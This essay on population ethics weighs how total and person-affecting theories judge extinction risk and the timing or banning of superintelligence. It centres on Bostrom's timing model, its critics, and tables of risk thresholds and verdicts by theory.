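B and C reduce the welfare of people alive today by the same amount. If lives in the great future have a welfare of 100 and lives in the drab one average roughly zero, each option adds about 10^20 units of expected welfare. Total utilitarians will be indifferent between B and C and reject A.

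The wide, hard rule gives no reason to choose B over A. B adds an expected 10^18 happy people, whom the rule ignores, and makes the living worse off. C replaces an expected 10^18 drab lives with as many great ones, which is worth 10^20 units. C is also better than B, because the contingent people in C have an average of 100, while those in B have an average of about 50, since half of them live in the drab future. The rule therefore requires choosing C.

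On Thomas's narrow views, most of what C achieves doesn't count, because the people in the great future would not be the people in the drab one. But C is still better than A on these views, because he assumes that the drab future contains some miserable lives and that their expected misery is greater than the loss to people already alive. Both hard views require C, both soft views permit B or C, and none of the four permits doing nothing. Thomas found this especially surprising for the narrow, soft view, which looks the most permissive.

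The result for the narrow, hard view depends on whether we offset misery with happiness before or after comparing the options. Suppose we can create Eve at 5 and Cain at −1, or create only Abel at 5. If Eve's happiness offsets Cain's misery before we compare the two options, either is permissible. If we treat the drab future this way, its happy lives cancel its misery, only the loss to the living remains, and we must do nothing. Thomas tentatively prefers to compare happiness with happiness first. Eve's 5 then matches Abel's 5, and nothing is left to offset Cain's −1. That seems right, since we can have the same happiness without creating Cain.

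His example also assumes that removing the extinction risk leaves living people worse off overall. In reality, as Thomas notes in his talk, an early extinction would kill about eight billion people, and every view counts those deaths. But leaving out their descendants makes an enormous difference to how much reducing the risk is worth.

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, cite an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid-deflection system could lower the chance of an extinction-level impact this century from one in a million to one in two million. They put the expected number of future people at 10^14, so the system would save 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, the expected number of lives saved falls to 4,000, at $5 million each. Greaves and colleagues estimate that the best short-term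 charities save a life for about £2,500.

Greaves and colleagues accept that extinction "would not be so bad" on a person-affecting view. But they argue that people with such views should still be strong longtermists, who think the long-run effects of many decisions matter most. Extinction is only one example of what Greaves and colleagues call a persistent state, a condition that tends to last once the world is in it. Advanced AI systems could have lasting influence over human affairs, so their values matter. Climate change could slow growth and leave later generations worse off indefinitely.

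This is right for wide views but needs qualifying for narrow ones. As in Carbon Policy, people a thousand years from now will owe their existence to what we do, so on a narrow view they cannot complain that a warmer climate made their good lives less good. On such a view, shaping AI or the climate keeps its long-run importance only if it affects how many people are miserable or how badly off they are.

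*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues for improving the long-run future in ways other than preventing extinction. In its example, a strong world government would eliminate a 1 per cent risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make the future 5 per cent less valuable. Even a total utilitarian should reject this government, since a 99 per cent chance of a future worth 100 is better than a certain 95. If the risk were 10 per cent, a total utilitarian should accept it, because the expected value would be 95 with the government and 90 without it. Under the wide, hard rule, the government would still be the worse option as far as future people are concerned, because the rule counts the fall from 100 to 95 but not the extra chance that people exist. Under a narrow view, neither effect would count as long as the lives were good, so the decision would depend on the interests of people who are alive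 now or will be born soon.

| Long-run aim | Total view | Wide views | Narrow views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making it more likely that happy people exist | can demand great sacrifices | cannot demand any by itself | cannot demand any by itself |
| Replacing good lives with better lives for different people | can demand great sacrifices | can demand great sacrifices | cannot demand any |
| Replacing miserable lives with happy ones | can demand great sacrifices | can demand great sacrifices | can demand great sacrifices |

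Thomas ended his talk by saying that a great many views will support the aim in the last row, which is to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives. Extinction would also prevent those lives. On his theories, however, if the lives in a future are good on average, the misery in it gives us a reason to look for a future with the same number of people and less misery, not a reason to prefer having no future people.

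## What is lost if superintelligence is never built

People alive today also have a great deal at stake in whether humanity builds superintelligence, and the choice is no longer hypothetical, since a US bill that Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) would ban it permanently. Never building it would change three things:

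- how long and how well existing people live
- how many happy people ever exist
- how many miserable people ever exist

For a total utilitarian, nearly all of the loss is happy people who would never exist. A defender of the Asymmetry can give these people no weight, but must still compare what people alive now would lose with the misery that humanity would avoid.

### Why the living may be in a hurry

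In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom also considered a utilitarian with a person-affecting view, for whom extinction is bad because it cuts lives short. Extinction in 2003 would have taken about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. Bostrom put that loss in the same range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, so on this view preventing extinction would be one important cause among several.

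More is at stake if some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space. Bostrom thought technological forecasts were too unreliable for anyone to put the chance of this below about 1 per cent. A 1 per cent chance of living for a billion years is worth ten million years in expectation if later years are worth as much as earlier ones, though he granted that they might not be. Great wealth adds little to happiness today, but future technology might provide better ways to turn resources into welfare.

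Person-affecting utilitarians want both humanity and the people alive now to survive, and these aims can conflict. A total utilitarian can wait ten million years for a slightly safer future, because it doesn't matter who lives in it. For a person-affecting utilitarian who hopes for astronomical benefits, a delay of two centuries is almost as bad as extinction, since everyone alive today would miss the benefits either way. On this argument, superintelligence is harder to postpone if possible people don't count.

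### Forty years or fourteen hundred

Bostrom (2026) put numbers on this conflict in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper about the interests of existing people. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it:

1. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left.
2. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. Life expectancy is then about 1,400 years.
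3. If the launch goes badly, which has a probability of x, everyone dies at once.
4. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means that x must be below about 97 per cent.

The general version allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m0 and m1 be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 the quality of life before and after. At a constant death rate of m, life expectancy is 1/m, so m0 is 1/40 and m1 is 1/1,400. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

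x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

The table gives the highest risk at which launching still benefits the living on this measure.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life is as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, pointing out that about 170,000 people already die every day. The bottom row is a useful test of that comparison, because a one-in-three chance of killing everyone in return for 20 more years each sounds like a terrible trade. Either we are bad at judging such gambles, or we care about more than the expected length of our own lives.

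### Waiting for a safer launch

A patient might put off surgery until the surgeons improve, and humanity might likewise wait for safer AI. Bostrom supposes that the risk of catastrophe starts at p0 and falls by a fixed proportion, g, every year. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but about one person in 40 dies in the meantime. If r = −ln(1 − g), the wait that gives the living the highest life expectancy is

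t = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. The best wait is then 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19 per cent. Waiting longer would still make the launch safer, but too many people would die before it happened.

Bostrom also considers people who care less about benefits the further off they are. The second figure in each cell below assumes a discount of 3 per cent a year.

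| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | now / now | now / never | now / never | now / never |
| 1% | now / now | now / 29 years | 14 years / 76 years | 31 years / 93 years |
| 10% | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 years / 11 years | 14 years / 16 years | 16 years / 17 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years / 2.6 years | 3.9 years / 3.9 years | 4.6 years / 4.6 years | 4.8 years / 4.9 years |

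(The paper prints 14.3 years instead of 31 for a starting risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year. A reader who recalculated the table noticed the misprint.)

The waits are longest when safety improves slowly, because waiting achieves nothing if safety doesn't improve at all, and the safety work is soon done if it improves quickly.

Discounting matters much more than the table suggests. At 3 per cent a year, 40 expected years are worth about 18 undiscounted years and 1,400 only about 33, so the threshold for launching now rather than never falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. The paper's most striking figure, 97 per cent, therefore depends on people caring as much about their lives a thousand years from now as about next year.

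Diminishing returns on extra years of life also favour caution. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. When he adds a moderate aversion to such gambles, the best waits before building superintelligence get somewhat longer. Giving priority to the worst-off shortens them, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and often cannot wait.

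In a more elaborate model, safety research goes fastest just after developers become able to build the system, because they can then study it directly. Bostrom tentatively advises reaching that point quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before using the system widely. He warns that a badly run pause could do harm, for instance by driving the work into secret military programmes, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

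### Consent and concern for others

The mathematician Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom's paper in *Full speed ahead!*. Bostrom counts only people alive today, and mostly how well their lives go rather than what they want, so his calculation leaves out Häggström's concern for future generations. Bostrom discusses people's concern for their relatives, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, since worrying about grandchildren favours delay and worrying about grandparents favours haste.

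Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, where Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint about the preferences that the model leaves out. Bostrom replied in the comments that he would not defend a purely person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex view, and that it helps to examine the parts separately. He added that a patient has the final say about surgery, but someone can still work out the risks and benefits beforehand.

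That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but the surgical analogy is imperfect because a patient can refuse an operation that others accept. One group's decision to build superintelligence exposes everybody to the risk, including young people with decades to lose and people who don't want to live for 1,400 years.

The average also doesn't show who benefits. One commenter doubted that everyone would get the new medicine. If only one person in ten did, and the rest still had 40 years left, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years. Launching would raise the average at any risk below 77 per cent, although nine people in ten would face the danger and gain nothing. Someone who takes individual complaints seriously has a strong reason to reject launching on those terms.

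### Killing 97 per cent of humanity

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk of catastrophe can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. A reader on LessWrong took this literally and proposed a deal in which 97 per cent of people die for certain and the other 3 per cent live for another 1,400 years. Average remaining life expectancy would be 42 years, two more than now, so the simple model favours the deal, as it does a launch with a 97 per cent risk.

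Nearly everyone would find the deal monstrous. The reader argued that the launch is worse because it would probably leave nobody alive. The deal would leave 240 million people, who could have children and carry on much of what we value. So anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the deal to the launch.

Bostrom answered that he had shown only that life expectancy would rise even with a 97 per cent risk, not that such a risk was acceptable, and that his later models included other considerations. He added that killing people at random may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. The deal would also treat people very unequally in the end, with a few living for centuries and the rest dying at once.

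These replies give reasons to object to the deal that do not apply to the launch, but they don't show that the launch is acceptable. The reader pointed out that the more careful models also allow large risks. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch under the undiscounted timing model is when the chance of killing everyone is still 32 per cent.

If only existing people's years count, losing all of humanity is worse than losing 97 per cent of it only because the last 3 per cent also die. The deal illustrates this feature of the person-affecting approach, which no adjustment to the model will remove.

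### Earlier generations and fates worse than death

Oliver Habryka, another LessWrong commenter, thought that if earlier generations had reasoned like this, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also objected more broadly that the approach is no basis for public decisions. Bostrom replied that governments already give little weight to possible people in future millennia, and that philosophers commonly work out the implications of a position without endorsing it.

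An all-or-nothing gamble for 1,400 years of life must have more than a 1 in 35 chance of success to beat a life expectancy of 40 years. No earlier generation had a method with anything like those odds, so under the simple model the gamble would not have been worth taking. But the required chance shrinks as the prize grows, and for the billion years that Bostrom imagined in 2003, it would only need to exceed 1 in 25 million. We can be glad that our ancestors never took such a gamble, but on the person-affecting view our existence would have given them no reason to refuse it.

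Another commenter objected that the model's worst outcome is death. Superintelligence might instead let a few powerful people keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of misery, each as bad as a normal year is good, launching would raise expected welfare only if the risk of failure were below about 49 per cent.

Superintelligence may not be the only route to longer lives. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing medicine developed by other means would make it reasonable to wait much longer, perhaps 50 years. A critic on LessWrong complained that he never estimates how likely this is. The likelihood matters because it affects how much living people would lose under a ban. If ordinary medicine could raise life expectancy to 200 years, the highest risk worth accepting would fall from 97 to 86 per cent. If medicine alone could raise it to 1,400 years, the living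 would need some other reason to accept any risk.

### Adding the people whom a launch would create

A successful launch would lead to a great many new people, whom Bostrom leaves out. On a strict view that counts the misery of new people but not their happiness, this omission changes everything. The following figures are an illustration and do not come from his paper:

1. At a 50 per cent risk, each living person can expect 700 years instead of 40, a gain of 660.
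2. For eight billion people, the total gain is about 5.3 trillion expected years of life.
3. Suppose that a miserable life lasts 50 years, and that each of those years cancels one good year. It would take about 106 billion such lives to cancel the gain.
4. These people exist only if the launch succeeds, which happens half the time. So a successful future would have to contain about 210 billion of them.

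That many miserable people would be a tiny share of the populations in earlier sections: about two in every 10^27 if 10^38 people lived, or about two in a million if humanity never left Earth and 10^17 people lived there over the next billion years. Unless superintelligence abolished misery almost completely, a successful launch would be a disaster on the strict view.

Eliminating the risk of failure would raise the break-even number of miserable lives only to about 218 billion, because the living would gain about twice as much but the miserable people would be certain to exist. The strict view also implies that if a successful launch would lead to more than about 224 billion miserable lives, it would be better for the launch to fail and kill everyone. Few supporters of a ban would want to rely on a theory with this implication.

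The theory may not even support a ban, because some people would still be miserable without superintelligence. If 1 per cent of the 10^17 people who might live on Earth without it had miserable lives, that would be 10^15 people, thousands of times more than 210 billion. A superintelligence that could cure almost all misery might then be the better choice, even for someone who sees no value in creating happy people. The choice depends on which future would contain more misery, which can't be worked out from the Asymmetry.

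If happy lives can justify creating miserable ones, the potential benefits to people alive now can still be a reason to build superintelligence. But greedy neutrality can cancel even those benefits, in which case a ban that deprived every living person of 1,360 years of life would not make the outcome worse.

### The people who would live without superintelligence

Humanity would still have descendants if it never built superintelligence, but they would soon be different people from the ones who would exist if it did. Narrow person-affecting views ignore how much happier one group would be than the other, as long as nobody in either group is miserable. On a wide person-affecting view, this difference can matter more than anything that happens to people already alive.

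Suppose that 10^17 people would live at welfare level 50 without superintelligence, and 10^38 people would live at level 100 with it. Under Thomas's wide, hard rule, we compare each of the 10^17 people in the smaller future with someone in the larger one, and ignore the remaining happy people. The person in the larger future would be 50 units better off in each comparison, so the reason to build superintelligence has a strength of 10^17 × 50 = 5 × 10^18 units.

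The rule uses expected numbers, so a 97 per cent risk of extinction reduces the expected number of later people to 3 × 10^36 but leaves their average welfare at 100. Since 3 × 10^36 is still far more than 10^17, the reason to build is as strong as before. The only reason against building is the loss to the eight billion people now alive, which is trivial by comparison. Disturbingly, a view meant to spare us from sacrificing ourselves for huge populations would thus require us to accept almost certain extinction so that whoever did exist would probably be happier.

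If lives after the launch averaged 49 instead of 100, the same rule would forbid launching, even if it were perfectly safe and the living gained 1,360 years each. Each of 10^17 people would lose one unit.

### Projects that need posterity

Some losses to the living have nothing to do with their health or lifespan. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will live out our natural lives, but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after we die. In a second scenario, people become infertile, so nobody dies early but no more children are born. He thinks most of us would be deeply distressed in either case, and would lose interest in much of what we now do. It would be hard to keep searching for a cancer cure that might take a century, or to care about reforming institutions that would soon have no members.

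If Scheffler is right, existing people have a strong interest in there being later generations. A person-affecting theorist can count this interest without giving any weight to the happiness of possible people.

But this interest mostly counts against a hasty launch, not against a ban. Our projects need people to carry them on, and a population of ten billion on Earth would provide them. Few people's plans depend on 10^38 lives in the Virgo Supercluster. Someone who has devoted their career to settling space would lose something if humanity never did it, as anyone does when their great ambition fails.

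We can add this interest to Bostrom's simple model. Suppose that each of us values humanity's survival as much as 40 more years of life, and that humanity survives unless the launch fails. The highest risk worth taking falls only from 97 to 94 per cent, because a successful launch would give each person so many more years of life (1,400). If the launch would raise remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold falls from 33 to 20 per cent. To lower the threshold from 97 to about 50 per cent, people would have to value humanity's survival as much as 1,400 years of their own lives.

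The reader who found the misprint asked how long people could wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk of killing everyone starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the selfish choice is to wait eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People who accepted 1,008 years instead could wait about 11 years, and the risk would fall from about 19 per cent to 6. A tenth is a large sacrifice, but someone with a thousand years ahead might hardly notice it. Even a modest concern for future generations can therefore justify a much longer delay than self-interest does.

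### Humanity as something worth preserving

Frick's suggestion that humanity is valuable in itself provides another reason to regret extinction, whatever the size of the population.

This value justifies waiting far longer than self-interest does. Bostrom's living people have reason to hurry because about 2.5 per cent of them die each year, but humanity survives those deaths. Suppose that other dangers give humanity a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, and that a successful superintelligence would remove them. If the risk of a failed launch starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, humanity's chance of survival is highest if we wait about 29 years rather than eight months. By then the risk of failure is below 1 per cent.

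At a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, humanity would last another thousand years on average. If superintelligence could extend that to millions of years, never building it would be a serious loss to anyone who values humanity's survival, even if the population never exceeded ten billion. This conclusion depends on the guess that superintelligence would make humanity safer in the long run. If it left the other dangers in place, this argument would give no reason to accept the risk of launching it.

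### What each theory implies

The table assumes that launching would raise living people's life expectancy despite some risk, and that humanity would continue on Earth without superintelligence. It also assumes that later lives would be better on average with superintelligence, but that trillions more people would be miserable because the population would be so much larger. Several verdicts would change if there were less misery or more danger to the living. The table leaves out posterity and the value of humanity, though most of these theories could include them.

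| Theory | Are the missing happy lives a loss? | What follows if humanity never builds superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | yes, and nearly the whole loss | a vastly worse outcome, though a long delay for safety is worthwhile |
| McMahan's weak reasons | yes, at a discount | a vastly worse outcome, unless enough later lives are miserable |
| Presentism and necessitarianism | no | wrong, because living people lose |
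| Minimising total harm | no | required, because misery and small shortfalls in later lives outweigh the loss to the living |
| Frick, Aaron and Li | no (for Li, only while nobody creates them) | the loss to the living counts against it, and later misery may count in its favour |
| Benatar's asymmetry | no | better, because fewer people come into existence |
| Only misery counts among new people | no | better, because fewer people are miserable |
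| Greedy neutrality | no | neither better nor worse, even though living people lose |
| Happy lives justify (narrow and hard) | no | wrong, because living people lose |
| Happy lives justify (narrow and soft) | no | permitted, if the happiness of the people who exist instead can justify the loss to the living |
| Thomas's wide, hard rule | only through the lower quality of later lives | wrong, mainly because later people are worse off |
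| Nebel's deontic Asymmetry | yes | a vastly worse outcome, but wrong only because it wrongs the living |
| Gloor's two perspectives | it depends on one's goals | no single verdict |
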